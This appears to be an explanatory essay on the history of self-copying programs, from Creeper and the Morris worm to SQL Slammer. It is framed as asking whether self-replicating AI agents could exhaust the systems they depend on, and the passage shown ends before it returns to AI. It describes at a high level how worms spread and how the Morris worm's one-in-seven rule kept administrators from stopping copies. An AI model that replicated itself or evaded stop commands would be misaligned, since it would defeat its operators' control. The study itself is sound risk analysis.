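# Self-copying software that spreads by accident, and whether replicating agents could destroy the systems they run on

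## Programs that copy themselves and the resources they use

A self-replicating program makes working copies of itself, which can make further copies. Programmers have written such programs as experiments, network tools and weapons, and a few began as coding mistakes. Some spread further or faster than their programmers intended, and some damaged the machines they ran on. The same could happen with AI agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a command line, to carry out tasks over many steps. The question is whether self-replicating agents released into a shared environment could ruin what they depend on.

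### Viruses, worms and fork bombs

A virus attaches its copies to other programs or to the start-up area of a disk. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one, and later writers start from this definition. The computer scientist Fred Cohen had built a virus in November 1983 to show to a security seminar. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes how he placed it at the start of vd, a program that drew a picture of the file structure on a Unix machine, and offered vd to other users on the system's bulletin board. Anyone who ran vd ran the virus first, and nobody noticed the delay of under half a second. A virus placed this way has the permissions of whoever runs it, so it can write itself into that user's programs and spread further when other people run them.

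A worm runs on its own and moves between machines over a network. Unlike a virus, it does not modify other programs, a distinction Spafford (1994) made in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*. Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, is an example. Each copy started 99 threads (strands of one program that run side by side), and according to Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, these threads generated random internet addresses and tried to break into the machines they found there. No user had to open or run anything. In the worm's first version, a hundredth thread sometimes defaced the server's web pages. That thread was the payload, the part of a self-replicating program that does something other than copying. Many such programs have no payload.

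A fork bomb stays on one machine and keeps starting copies of itself until the machine stops responding. It is named after fork, the Unix instruction that duplicates a running program, or process. *Overload Attacks*, part of the system administrators' handbook *Practical UNIX & Internet Security*, explains that every process executes the instruction, so one becomes two, two become four, and so on until the system cannot support another. Killing one copy doesn't help because another takes its place, so the handbook recommends freezing all the copies first and then killing them together.

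Specialists have argued over what these terms cover. Bontchev complains in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* that Cohen's mathematical definition of a virus is so wide that it includes an ordinary disk-copying utility when the utility is on the disk it copies. The narrower everyday meanings are more useful for thinking about damage, because they separate copies that sit inside other programs from copies that cross a network or pile up on one machine.

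### What the copies need

Strictly speaking, the computer does the copying, and each of these programs is only a list of instructions. Spafford compared a virus to the blueprints for a photocopier. Someone could build the machine from the blueprints and then use it to duplicate them, but nobody would say the blueprints had reproduced themselves. Every copy therefore needs a working host, which is the machine it runs on (in biology, the cell or organism).

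The copies' substrate is everything they need in order to run: processor time, memory, storage, network capacity, and the people who keep these working. The four machine resources are standard in computer security, and SEI, the software engineering institute at Carnegie Mellon University, lists exactly these as what a resource exhaustion attack uses up. Shortages can be easy to miss, because a machine can stop doing useful work when one small part of the substrate runs out, even if plenty of the rest is left. For example, an operating system has a limited supply of numbers for labelling its processes. Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* treats these numbers as a fundamental resource because a program can easily use them all up before reaching its memory limit. A disk with plenty of free space also can't store new files once it has no free inodes, the records that describe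 files.

People who run computers have long counted human upkeep as a resource. Practical UNIX & Internet Security's *Denial of Service Attacks and Solutions* lists the time of "a harried system administrator", along with disk space and processor share, among the things one user can take from all the others. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989), a memo on the 1988 Morris worm, reproduces an ethics statement by a US National Science Foundation panel that lists people, along with bandwidth and computers, among the resources that network abuse wastes. Machines also need power and cooling, which people have to keep running and which CERT (1997), a centre that publishes security advisories, included among the things an attacker can cut off.

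Bontchev judged that viruses had done most of their damage by using up staff time, because the time and money people spent removing them far outweighed the data that destructive payloads erased. Staff time differs from the other four parts because the people who keep the machines running also remove the copies, so a program that ties them up delays its own removal.

### Exhaustion and overwriting

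Copies can harm a system in two ways, and a simple test tells them apart. Suppose somebody removes every copy. What is left?

If the machine works as it did before once the copies are removed, the harm was exhaustion, meaning the copies had used up a resource. A fork bomb is the clearest example. If stored data or code is still missing or wrong after the copies are removed, the harm was overwriting. The administrators' handbook makes nearly the same distinction, between attacks that overload a resource and attacks that destroy one.

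Viruses that look alike from outside can do different damage to the programs they infect. Spafford classifies most viruses as add-ons, which append their code to a program and change its start-up information. They leave the original code almost untouched, so careful cleaning can restore the program. Intrusive viruses, which were rare, overwrite some or all of the original code. Deleting the virus doesn't bring that code back, so the owner needs a clean copy of the program.

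A fork bomb can also lead to data loss during the repair, even if it overwrites no files itself. When a machine has no room for another process, an administrator may be unable to log in, or even to list the processes that need killing, and may be tempted to switch the power off and on. Practical UNIX & Internet Security warns against this because data not yet written to disk may be lost, and the interruption can damage data already there.

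### Four things that can be accidental

Four separate things about an outbreak can be accidental: that the program copies itself at all, how fast it copies, how far it spreads, and what damage it does. A yes or no is therefore not enough to answer the common question of whether an outbreak was an accident.

Copying by pure mistake happens mostly with fork bombs. A bad coding error occasionally produces one, according to the *fork bomb* entry (1994) in FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing. In *On the Security of UNIX* (1977), Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of Unix, warned more broadly that malfunctioning programs could easily use up disk space, files and processes, and that Unix had almost no defence against this. A worm is much less likely to arise by mistake because it has to find other machines and get into them. Spafford thought worms were rare because their writers needed to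 know both the network services and the systems at the other end.

A self-copying program can fail by spreading too slowly or by copying itself too often. The first version of Code Red started its random number generator from a fixed value, so copies on different machines all worked through the same lists of addresses. Staniford and colleagues report that it spread only linearly and never infected many machines. Six days later, a version with that bug fixed reached almost every vulnerable server on the internet. Some early viruses infected the same host repeatedly, which used up its memory and revealed the infection. Later virus writers added a marker so that the virus could check whether it had already infected a host.

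A virus's author has least control over where it spreads, because it travels wherever people share software. Bontchev pointed out that it may reach a kind of system that did not exist when it was written, so its author could not have tested it there. Much of the unplanned damage starts when a virus reaches systems its author did not anticipate. Spafford attributed most of the damage from all computer viruses to bugs and unforeseen interactions with the host. Bontchev was adding up costs rather than describing causes, but both attributed the smaller share to deliberate destruction, at least among the viruses of the early 1990s.

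A program can therefore be deliberate in one respect and accidental in another. Cohen meant his 1983 virus to copy itself, controlled its reach by triggering every infection by hand, and gave it no harmful payload. The speed still surprised him. In each of five trials he obtained full rights over the system within an hour, and on average in under thirty minutes. The Morris worm, which overloaded machines across the internet in November 1988, was clearly designed to copy itself, but Reynolds found the computing community split over whether its release was an accident.

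### How copies multiply

A program that doubles from one copy reaches 1,024 copies after ten doublings and passes a million after twenty. Its doubling time is how long each doubling takes while hosts are still plentiful. Raising a limit on the number of copies does little to delay the program reaching it. A fork bomb limited to 100 processes per user, the example in the administrators' handbook, reaches the limit during its seventh doubling, and with a limit of 100,000 it would do so during its seventeenth. The low limit helps because it leaves the rest of the machine's resources for other users.

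A worm meets a different ceiling, because it needs new hosts and the supply is finite. The standard description is the logistic equation:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected hosts, N is the number of possible hosts, and β is the number of new hosts one infected host infects per hour while nearly all the others are clean. The left-hand side is the number of new infections per hour. On the right, βI is what that number would be if every attempt reached a clean host, and (1 − I/N) is the share of hosts that are still clean. Starting from one infected host, the solution is I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−βt)), and the early doubling time is about 0.693/β hours.

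Take N = 10,000 and β = 0.693 per hour, so that the early doubling time is one hour.

| Hours | Copies if doubling never slowed | Infected hosts on the logistic curve | New hosts per hour at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 22 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 584 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 4,503 | 1,716 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 8,676 | 796 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 9,906 | 65 |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 9,994 | 4 |

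For the first ten hours the two curves are hard to tell apart, and at hour ten more than nine-tenths of the machines are still clean. Six hours later most of them are infected. Growth then tapers off, although no machine has broken and nobody has tried to stop the worm. When 9,900 hosts carry the worm, 99 of every 100 attempts reach a machine that already has it, so all 9,900 together infect about 69 new hosts an hour, the same number that 100 infected hosts did near the start.

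Real outbreaks have followed this curve fairly closely. Staniford and colleagues fitted it to the attack traffic that one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, recorded on July 19, 2001. They estimated a β of about 1.8 per hour for the repaired Code Red, a doubling time of about 23 minutes. The number of copies levelled off a few hours before the worm's built-in shut-off at midnight, so a shortage of hosts ended the growth. The rate of spread also depends on a program's surroundings. When the same code became active again on August 1, β was only about 0.7, close to the worked example. Staniford and colleagues infer that random guesses found a victim less often because a little under 40% as many vulnerable servers remained.

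The model assumes that N is fixed, that copies choose targets at random, that every infected host attacks at the same rate, and that infected hosts stay infected. It has no term for harm. A flat curve means only that new infections have stopped. Existing copies keep searching for targets, and their traffic rises with their number, so the load on the network is highest once growth has ended. A model in which copies disable their hosts also needs virulence and the basic reproduction number. Virulence is the rate at which a replicator kills or disables its hosts. The basic reproduction number is the average number of new hosts that one infected host infects while nearly all others are still uninfected.

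### Three outcomes

When copies exhaust a system's resources, the loss of service is normally temporary, because people remove the copies and work resumes. Data that the copies overwrite is lost permanently unless a clean version survives elsewhere. The third outcome, permanent loss of the computing base, is much harder to reach. It would have to be impossible to repair or replace the machines or reinstall their software, or the people able to do that work would have to be gone.

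Temporary disruption is easy to confuse with permanent destruction, as a comparison in one of the field's founding papers shows. Cohen imagined a virus that spreads silently and then, on a set date, puts every infected computer into an endless loop. He compared it to a disease that infects everyone it touches and kills them all at one moment, leaving only a few remote villages alive. But he expected milder effects on computers. He thought such a virus would probably stop most computer use "for a significant period of time", and that undoing the damage might take a great deal of work. Unlike the people killed by the disease, a computer stuck in a loop can recover, because it still works and somebody can restart it from a clean disk.

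## Programs that spread further than their authors intended

Between the early 1970s and 1988, programmers released several self-copying programs, some as experiments, some for convenience, and one for reasons that people still dispute. In most cases the author, or someone who helped clean up, wrote down what happened. These accounts are usually less dramatic than the stories later told about the programs, and they make it easier to see which control failed.

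### Creeper and Reaper

Bob Thomas wrote Creeper at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how Creeper would start to print a file on a machine running the Tenex operating system, stop, find another Tenex machine, move there with its files and current state, and carry on. It used one machine at a time, so it did not yet replicate itself. Ray Tomlinson then made a version that sometimes copied itself as well as moving. A companion program, Reaper, travelled the network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out.

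Some four decades later, Tomlinson answered emailed questions from a blogger, js, in *Q&A with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper “Virus”*. He explained that Thomas had been building a system called RSEXEC, which let a program move with its data to a less busy computer and continue running there. Creeper demonstrated that this worked. The operators of the other machines had to agree before anyone could install RSEXEC, and the team ran Creeper only a few times, mostly on its own computers. Creeper could have visited 28 sites at most, and Tomlinson said that it caused no unintended problems.

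He did see that a buggy program might fail to detect that it had already visited a set of data, and then go on copying itself from site to site forever. That possibility led him to write Reaper, although he also said he wrote it purely for the satisfaction of having done it.

In popular accounts, Creeper caused an outbreak. According to Scientific American's *The first computer virus spawned an arms race in software*, it "infected the ARPANET" and triggered the first antivirus program. In a story circulating by 1984, Creeper crowded useful programs out of a company's computers until Reaper destroyed every copy. Tomlinson didn't describe an outbreak, though he was recalling events from long before. Shoch and Hupp, who consulted ARPANET veterans about a decade after the event, don't mention one either, but they warn that their history is probably incomplete and not fully accurate.

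### ANIMAL and PERVADE

John Walker's game ANIMAL spread without anyone's permission, as he intended. Walker, a programmer at a large American engineering company, wrote it for Univac mainframes in 1974. The game guesses which animal the player is thinking of. Other Univac users asked for it, and because there was no network, he had to post each copy on magnetic tape. In January 1975 he wrote PERVADE, a subroutine that any program could call, so that the game would distribute itself. *The Animal Episode* reprints a letter Walker wrote about it in February 1985.

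While a player answered ANIMAL's questions, PERVADE ran as a separate process and examined every directory the player could use. If a directory had no copy of the game, or an older version, PERVADE wrote the current one there. Other users found the game in shared directories and played it, and PERVADE then copied it into the directories they could use. Eventually somebody with special privileges played, and PERVADE put a copy in the system library, which made the game available to everyone on the machine. Within days the game was in every directory of a system with hundreds of users and tens of thousands of files. Like Cohen's virus eight years later, PERVADE used the ordinary permissions of whoever ran it and exploited no flaw in the operating system.

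The game spread to other sites on tapes that Univac users regularly exchanged. About a week after Walker released ANIMAL in San Francisco, it was well established on a company machine near Washington, D.C. Several people told him that it had also turned up on Univac's own software distribution tapes, but he never confirmed this.

Walker had taken care to avoid damage. Before writing anything, PERVADE extensively checked the status of the user's files so that it would not destroy an unrelated program with the same name. It also kept only one small copy in each directory and overwrote the old version when it installed a new one, so the number of copies could never exceed the number of directories. Walker had thought of more prolific variants, which he called PERVADE SQUARED and PERVADE FACTORIAL, that would have filled up all the files on a system, but he never released them.

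He reports only one nuisance, which came from an obscure Univac feature. If a user typed only a directory's name, the computer ran the program most recently added to it. Engineers near Washington started some of their own software this way, so a user who wanted a thermal design program was often asked to think of an animal instead. This was a mild case of the problem Bontchev described, in which a self-copying program reaches a system its author did not have in mind.

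ANIMAL stopped spreading by coincidence in 1976, when Univac released a new operating system that changed the format of the tables PERVADE examined. The system had been designed before PERVADE existed. When PERVADE ran on it, it found no file that was safe to write, so it wrote nothing. The game still worked, and people went on playing it for years without knowing its history. A programmer could easily have adapted PERVADE to the new tables, but Walker no longer worked with Univac machines and nobody else did it.

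A different ending became famous. *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats*, Dewdney's 1985 magazine column, printed a letter from David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In Clark's version, copies of the game ANIMAL clogged a company's disks until somebody released a rival that copied itself twice each time it ran, replaced all the originals and, after a certain date, deleted itself. Walker, who knew this rival as HUNTER, says it never existed, though his colleagues had discussed something like it. He pointed out that copying itself twice would have achieved nothing, because the aim was only to replace the copy already in each directory. He also doubted that the plan could work, because any copy of ANIMAL that remained after HUNTER deleted itself could start the spread again, including copies on archive tapes that people keep for decades.

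Walker's account is better evidence than Clark's. Walker had written the program, and he sent the column's author the source code and a description of the episode written at the time. Clark was retelling a story about a company he did not name.

### A fork bomb made by mistake

Dewdney's column also describes a case in which the copying itself was an accident. Ruth Lewart, a reader in New Jersey, was preparing to demonstrate a teaching program on her company's time-sharing system. When the system slowed down, she switched to a backup machine, which worked well for about three minutes and then stopped responding. Nobody could log on or off.

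Lewart realised that she had used the ampersand to separate fields on her terminal's screen. The operating system also used that character to start a background process. She concluded that the computer had read the ampersands on her screen as commands and started several processes, each of which started more. She had made a fork bomb, although she had written no code meant to copy anything. She made a frantic long-distance call to explain the cause, and the operators shut down and restarted the mainframe. After she changed the character, the program ran without trouble.

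### The Xerox PARC worm

John Shoch and Jon Hupp, of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), carefully planned how their software would copy itself, but one night it still crashed about 100 machines. The center had more than 100 small computers called Altos, linked by a local network. *Worms and Distributed Computations* (Cox, 2008) explains that an Alto could hold only one program in memory at a time, so people tended to close their programs before going home. At night many of the machines did nothing but test their own memory, and Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them together as one large computer.

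They used "worm" for a single computation spread over several machines, and called the part on each machine a segment. Every segment carried a number that stated how many machines the whole worm should occupy. If the worm was short of machines, a segment recruited another as follows:

1. The segment worked upwards through the network's machine numbers, starting from its own, and sent each machine a message asking whether it was idle.
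2. A machine that was running the memory test replied that it was.
3. The segment asked that machine to restart over the network and to load its program from the segment instead of from the usual server.
4. The machine restarted, fetched a copy of the worm and became a new segment.

The segments also sent one another regular status reports. With n segments, each round of reports took n(n − 1) messages, which is 6 for a worm of three segments and 9,900 for a worm of 100. If a segment sent no report for some time, the others treated it as dead and assigned one machine to find a replacement.

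One evening Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running to test this mechanism. In the morning they found that dozens of Altos had crashed. When somebody restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon took over the machine again and crashed it. The researchers guessed that a copy of the program had been corrupted while moving between machines, so that its start-up code no longer ran properly.

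If Altos were crashing while they loaded the worm, the limit on copies would not have helped, because it applied only to working segments. A machine that crashed never became a segment, so the worm would still have been one short and would have tried the next idle machine. Each failure would have disabled another Alto without bringing the worm closer to its target. Without intervention, the search could have continued until no idle machines were left.

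Nobody could tell which machines were still running the worm, and some were in rooms that were locked that morning. But the researchers had vaguely worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. From a separate control program, they sent a packet over the network that stopped every segment of the worm. The packet could not restart the Altos that had already crashed, because they were not running any program that could accept a network request. Somebody had to walk to each one and restart it.

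The crashes destroyed no files, because Shoch and Hupp had written every worm program without a disk driver, the code needed to use a disk. A user might go home and leave a disk spinning in the machine, and writing on it would have been "a profoundly antisocial act". They also left the driver out to win the trust of everyone whose machine a worm might enter, since the worms depended on those people's cooperation. The researchers never found a worm that had tried to write on a local disk.

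Worms could also grow too large even when the program was not corrupted. If someone disconnected the cable between a worm's two segments, each would stop receiving reports from the other, treat it as lost and recruit a new partner. When the cable was reconnected, there would be two worms of two segments each, occupying twice as many machines as intended. A link that carried messages in only one direction caused similar trouble, because one segment still received reports while the other received none and tried to recruit a replacement.

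The researchers made the worms more stable by having segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that kept failing to receive reports from the others was programmed to treat itself as faulty and shut down. The researchers also wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network from outside, restricted or shut down any worm that grew beyond set limits, and kept a log for diagnosing failures later. After the test period, the worms ran without faults until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

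Even an orderly shutdown needed planning. One worm tested the network connections of up to 120 machines, and afterwards they all had to reload the memory test from a server. That many simultaneous requests could overwhelm the server, so each machine waited a roughly random time before sending its request.

### The Christmas Tree EXEC

In December 1987, users of IBM mainframes began receiving an emailed Christmas card that contained a program written in REXX, a command language. When a user ran the program, it drew a Christmas tree on the screen and also sent a copy of the card to everyone on the user's address lists. The resulting traffic brought down IBM's worldwide network and BITNET, a network that linked universities. Strictly speaking, the card was not a worm, because it could not run until a person started it.

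That requirement was the main check on the card's spread, but it was a weak one. Suppose, using invented figures, that each user's lists hold 50 names and only one recipient in ten runs the card. Each run then sends 50 messages and leads to five more runs, so the basic reproduction number is 5. The number of runs per round goes 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, and the 625 runs in the fifth round send 31,250 messages. The network has to carry all of these, including the nine-tenths that nobody runs. The card would die out only if fewer than one recipient in 50 ran it, and people are inclined to open a Christmas card from someone they know. In reality some messages would reach people who already had the card, but it could still spread fast even if most people ignored it.

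The copying was deliberate, since someone had to write the mailing instruction, but the author may not have expected the greeting to stop two networks.

### The Morris worm

The most disruptive of these programs appeared on the evening of November 2, 1988. It broke into VAX and Sun 3 computers running versions of Berkeley Unix by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in the programs that handled mail and user information. Within days the *New York Times* named its author as Robert T. Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell.

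The worm's code is poor evidence of what Morris meant it to do. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford notes that it contained no instructions to damage anything, though an author this skilled could easily have added some. He also found no mechanism for halting the spread. Starting the worm required a complicated set of instructions, so Spafford thought it unlikely that anyone had started it by accident or had expected it to stay local. He called any further talk of motive speculation, since Morris had made no statement. According to Reynolds, those who called the release an accident thought the program had escaped during testing.

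Morris had provided for the danger of too many copies on one machine. Each copy tried to contact any other copy on the same computer through an agreed connection point. If two copies made contact, one of them, chosen at random, was marked to quit. Spafford found three reasons why copies accumulated anyway:

- The marked copy did not quit at once. It first worked part of the way through a list of likely passwords.
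- On a heavily loaded machine the attempt at contact could fail, and both copies might then carry on indefinitely. Overloading therefore weakened the control that was meant to prevent it.
- One copy in seven, again at random, never looked for other copies at all and kept running.

Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overloading. The rule may have been meant as a defense. Without it, an administrator could have set up a fake copy at the connection point, and real copies that contacted it would have quit.

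Suppose 14 new copies reach a machine every hour, and a marked copy takes half an hour to quit. On average, two of the 14 never check. Each of the other 12 causes one copy to be marked, so about six copies are waiting to quit at any moment, in addition to the one ordinary copy that survives.

| Hours | Copies that never check | Copies waiting to quit | Ordinary survivor | Total | Total if every copy checked |
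|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 15 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 6 | 1 | 23 | 8 |
| 12 | 24 | 6 | 1 | 31 | 8 |

The delay in quitting adds a fixed number of copies, but the one-in-seven rule adds more every hour for as long as copies keep arriving. They did keep arriving, because each copy kept its own list of the machines it had infected and had no access to the others' lists. An attempt on an infected host is wasted in the logistic model, but here it could add another copy. After 12 hours on a machine, a copy also cleared the infected machines from its list and could attack them again. The arrival rate in the table is reasonable. Spafford's chronology lists more than 225 attempts from Cornell computers on one machine at the University of Chicago in seven and a half hours, about 30 an hour. If all of them had succeeded, about 32 copies that never checked would have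 been running by morning.

The load average, a measure of how busy a Unix system is, counts the processes that are running or waiting to run. At the University of Utah, it reached 100 within about an hour of infection. Princeton's main computer crashed after its load average reached 68. Machines elsewhere failed when they ran out of process-table entries or swap space, the disk area that extends memory.

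The worm did its damage by exhausting computers' resources. It did not delete system files or modify existing files, according to an analysis that Reynolds summarises, although its own temporary files could use up disk space.

The worm also delayed its own removal. Morris telephoned Andy Sudduth of Harvard, and at 3:34 on the first morning Sudduth anonymously posted three short instructions for stopping the worm. Overloaded machines and networks held up the message for well over a day. At Purdue University, Spafford's machines were too busy to show him his mail, which included a warning about the worm and a fix. Some administrators disconnected their sites to protect them and so could not receive the instructions either.

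People ended the outbreak by sharing what they learned by telephone and over the parts of the network that still worked. Programmers at Berkeley had a partial repair for the mail program within 12 hours of the worm's discovery. Repaired machines at Purdue then became infected again because the worm had other ways in. That evening, Purdue staff confirmed a simple defence: creating a directory with a particular name where the worm tried to put a file. Reynolds says most computers were clear within 48 to 72 hours. Network monitors still recorded occasional infection attempts in early December.

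Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. Spafford writes of "thousands" in one place and less than 5% of a network of over 60,000 machines in another. Five per cent of 60,000 is 3,000, so both can be true only if the total was roughly 2,000 to 3,000. He gives no count to support either description. Popular accounts often repeat a figure of 6,000, which would be a tenth of the network and about twice his upper limit. The total can't be estimated from local reports because sites varied so much. At one centre of the research institute SRI, staff shut down over 120 machines and found between a third and a half of them infected, while at the University of Pennsylvania the worm attacked but found no vulnerable machines.

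### How the controls compare

These programs had very different controls over their numbers, over how people could stop them and over what they could do to stored files.

| Program | Limit on copies | Stop command | Protection of stored files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creeper (copying version) | None documented, but at most 28 sites | Reaper, a separate program | None documented |
| ANIMAL | One per directory | None | Checks before every write |
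| PARC worm | A set number of segments | Special packet | No disk driver |
| Christmas Tree EXEC | None known, but a person had to run each copy | None known | None known |
| Morris worm | Check for another copy, which one in seven skipped | None | No code to damage files |

ANIMAL's limit held because it was simple. PERVADE checked a directory and either kept the copy there or replaced it, so the limit didn't depend on how many copies existed elsewhere. The limits on the PARC and Morris worms depended on messages between copies, and those messages could fail.

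The programs also reacted differently when information was missing. PERVADE stopped writing when it could no longer interpret the system's tables. A PARC segment that received no reports searched for another machine, and a copy of the Morris worm that failed to make contact kept running. Faults in both worms therefore tended to produce more copies.

Of the five, only the PARC worm had a stop command that reached every copy at once. This was practical because everyone on its network was on the same side. If the Morris worm had obeyed a stop command, any administrator who discovered the command could have ended the outbreak. The one-in-seven rule may have been meant to prevent that kind of interference.

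The damage was temporary mainly because stored files survived. About 100 Altos crashed but needed only a restart, because the program that crashed them could not write to a disk. The Morris worm could write to disks, and the files on thousands of machines were safe only because its author had included no code to damage them. Some disk viruses of the same decade did include such code.

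## Copies that exhaust the machine or network they share

Two computers can fill a network with copies of messages, even without a self-copying program, if each is programmed to respond to a duplicate message by sending another duplicate.

### A file transfer that repeated itself

The Trivial File Transfer Protocol (TFTP) is a simple set of rules for sending a file from one computer to another. The sender splits the file into numbered blocks and sends them one at a time. The receiver answers each block with an acknowledgement that carries the same number, and the sender waits for it before sending the next block. Networks sometimes lose messages, so if no acknowledgement arrives within a set time, the sender sends the block again.

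The early rules contained a further precaution. A machine that received an old message for a second time could resend whatever it had sent most recently. This helps if the network has really lost a message, but if the message is only late, it starts a chain of duplicates. RFC 1123, a set of requirements for internet software, includes a worked example, which Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Sorcerer's Apprentice Syndrome* reprints. Starting from block 5, it runs as follows:

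1. The sender sends block 5. The receiver acknowledges it, but the network delays the acknowledgement.
2. The sender's timer runs out, and it sends block 5 again.
3. The receiver gets block 5 a second time and acknowledges it a second time.
4. The delayed acknowledgement arrives, and the sender sends block 6.
5. The second acknowledgement of block 5 arrives. Because this is an old message, the sender resends its current block, which is block 6.
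6. The receiver has now received block 6 twice, and it acknowledges it twice.
7. The sender responds to the two acknowledgements by sending block 7 twice.

The timer ran out only once, in step 2, but every block from number 6 onwards crosses the network twice, and so does every acknowledgement. The file still arrives intact if the transfer finishes.

In an online exchange with Stanonik (1985), Larry Allen of Apollo Computer explained that if the timer runs out too early again, every packet goes out three times, and each further early retransmission adds another copy. Allen wrote that this quickly reduced performance to zero and that connections eventually timed out. He credited Michael Greenwald of MIT with finding the fault.

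Sending 1,000 remaining blocks should take 2,000 messages, counting the acknowledgements. It takes 4,000 after one early retransmission and 6,000 after two. This growth is much slower than a fork bomb's doubling, but one early retransmission can lead to another. Congestion often causes the first late acknowledgement, and the duplicates tend to cause more delays, which make the timer run out again. The repetition stops if the network drops one of the duplicates.

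RFC 1123 fixes the bug by forbidding the sender to resend the current block when a duplicate acknowledgement arrives. In the example, the sender would ignore the second acknowledgement in step 5, and the duplicates would end there. It would still resend a block whenever its timer ran out, so the transfer could recover from real losses. In the repair Allen described, the receiver repeats an acknowledgement only when its own timer runs out. Either repair works because the loop continues only if both machines respond to duplicates. With the RFC 1123 rule, the receiver no longer needs a timer, which is useful when TFTP is part of a small start-up program.

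Engineers named the bug the Sorcerer's Apprentice Syndrome, after the story of an apprentice who cannot stop an enchanted broom from fetching water. The file blocks contained no instructions, so they did not replicate themselves, but the network still had to carry all the copies.

### The ARPANET failure of October 27, 1980

A similar fault made the whole ARPANET unusable for several hours. Engineers at Bolt Beranek and Newman diagnosed the failure, and Eric Rosen, who worked there, explained it in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (RFC 789, 1981).

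Small computers called IMPs forwarded the ARPANET's traffic. Each IMP regularly sent an update listing the neighbours it could reach and the average delay on each line. Its neighbours passed the update to all their neighbours, and it normally reached the entire network in about a tenth of a second.

Sequence numbers were supposed to stop old updates from circulating. An IMP accepted an update and passed it on only if it was later than the last one it had accepted from the same source. Otherwise the IMP discarded it. The sequence number had six bits, so it counted from 0 to 63 and then began again at 0. An update numbered 2 could therefore be newer than one numbered 62. To allow for this, the software treated update n as later than update m if either of two conditions held:

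- (a) n > m and n − m ≤ 32
- (b) n < m and m − n > 32

On October 27, the IMPs' memories were full of updates from one machine, IMP 50. These were all copies of three updates that differed only in their sequence numbers (8, 40 and 44).

| Pair | Difference | Condition met | Later update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 40 | 32 | (a) | 40 |
| 40 and 44 | 4 | (a) | 44 |
| 44 and 8 | 36 | (b) | 8 |

An IMP that held update 8 accepted 40 and sent it to its neighbours. It then accepted and sent 44, then 8 again. Each update counted as later than one of the others, so the three could circulate indefinitely.

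In binary, 44 is 101100, 40 is 101000 and 8 is 001000, so each number is the previous one with a single 1 changed to 0. Rosen concluded from this that IMP 50 had probably sent only update 44, and that faulty hardware had dropped a bit from it twice. IMP 50 had been malfunctioning just before the failure, and its neighbour, IMP 29, was known to be dropping bits. The software could detect a damaged update as it arrived, but an IMP resending an update rebuilt it from tables in its own memory. The designers had decided that checking those tables every time would take too much processor time or memory. The hardware could also check for dropped bits, but the operators had turned this check off because it raised too many false alarms and halted the machines.

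The updates took most of the IMPs' processor time and storage space. IMPs tested the lines between them by exchanging short messages. When they had no space to receive these messages, they marked working lines as dead. Restarting a single IMP helped only until it rejoined the network, because its neighbours then sent it the same updates. Shutting down the source, IMP 50, would have achieved nothing because it was off the network the whole time.

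The designers had let each IMP create at most a dozen updates a minute, to keep this process from using too many resources. But the limit didn't cover forwarding old updates, which the IMPs were doing here.

Within an hour the engineers knew how to restore the network. They wrote a patch that made every IMP ignore updates from IMP 50. Such a patch normally reached all the IMPs in minutes, but this one took several more hours because the IMPs were mostly unattended and the engineers could control them only through the failed network. Rosen noted that restarting every IMP at once would have ended the problem immediately. Eight years later, overloading also delayed the fix for the Morris worm.

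To prevent a repeat, the engineers planned to change "≤" to "<" in condition (a). With that change, 40 is no longer later than 8, because they differ by exactly 32. An IMP that held update 8 would have rejected both of the others, and the circulation would have stopped. The new rule prevents any loop that arises when one number loses two bits in turn, but updates numbered 0, 21 and 42 would still circulate, since 21 is later than 0, 42 is later than 21, and 0 is later than 42 under condition (b). Rosen warned that related problems might still arise. He wanted the IMPs to detect when any important process was using too many resources and to put themselves into a state from which staff could reload them.

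### SQL Slammer

The SQL Slammer worm was designed to copy itself, and it did so as fast as its hosts' connections allowed. It appeared on January 25, 2003, and entered computers through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had already published a patch for the flaw.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains why Slammer spread so fast. Code Red had to open a connection to each possible victim and wait for a reply. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, which an infected machine sent to random addresses without waiting for an answer. A connection of 100 megabits per second can carry about 30,000 such packets a second. The highest rate the researchers observed from one machine was 26,000 a second, and the average during early growth was about 4,000. A set of slides, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, puts Code Red at about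 six attempts a second.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, in the worm's first minute. Estimates of Code Red's doubling time range from 23 to 37 minutes. The researchers recorded 74,856 addresses infected with Slammer in the first half hour, but the true total was higher because mistakes in the worm's random number generator kept many copies from ever probing the monitored addresses.

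At first the spread matched the logistic curve closely. If it had kept doing so, Slammer would have gone from one infected host to nine-tenths of the 75,000 vulnerable hosts in about 2 minutes and 45 seconds. But growth slowed after about three minutes because large parts of the network had no capacity left. Moore and colleagues could establish only that the worm had infected more than nine-tenths of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes.

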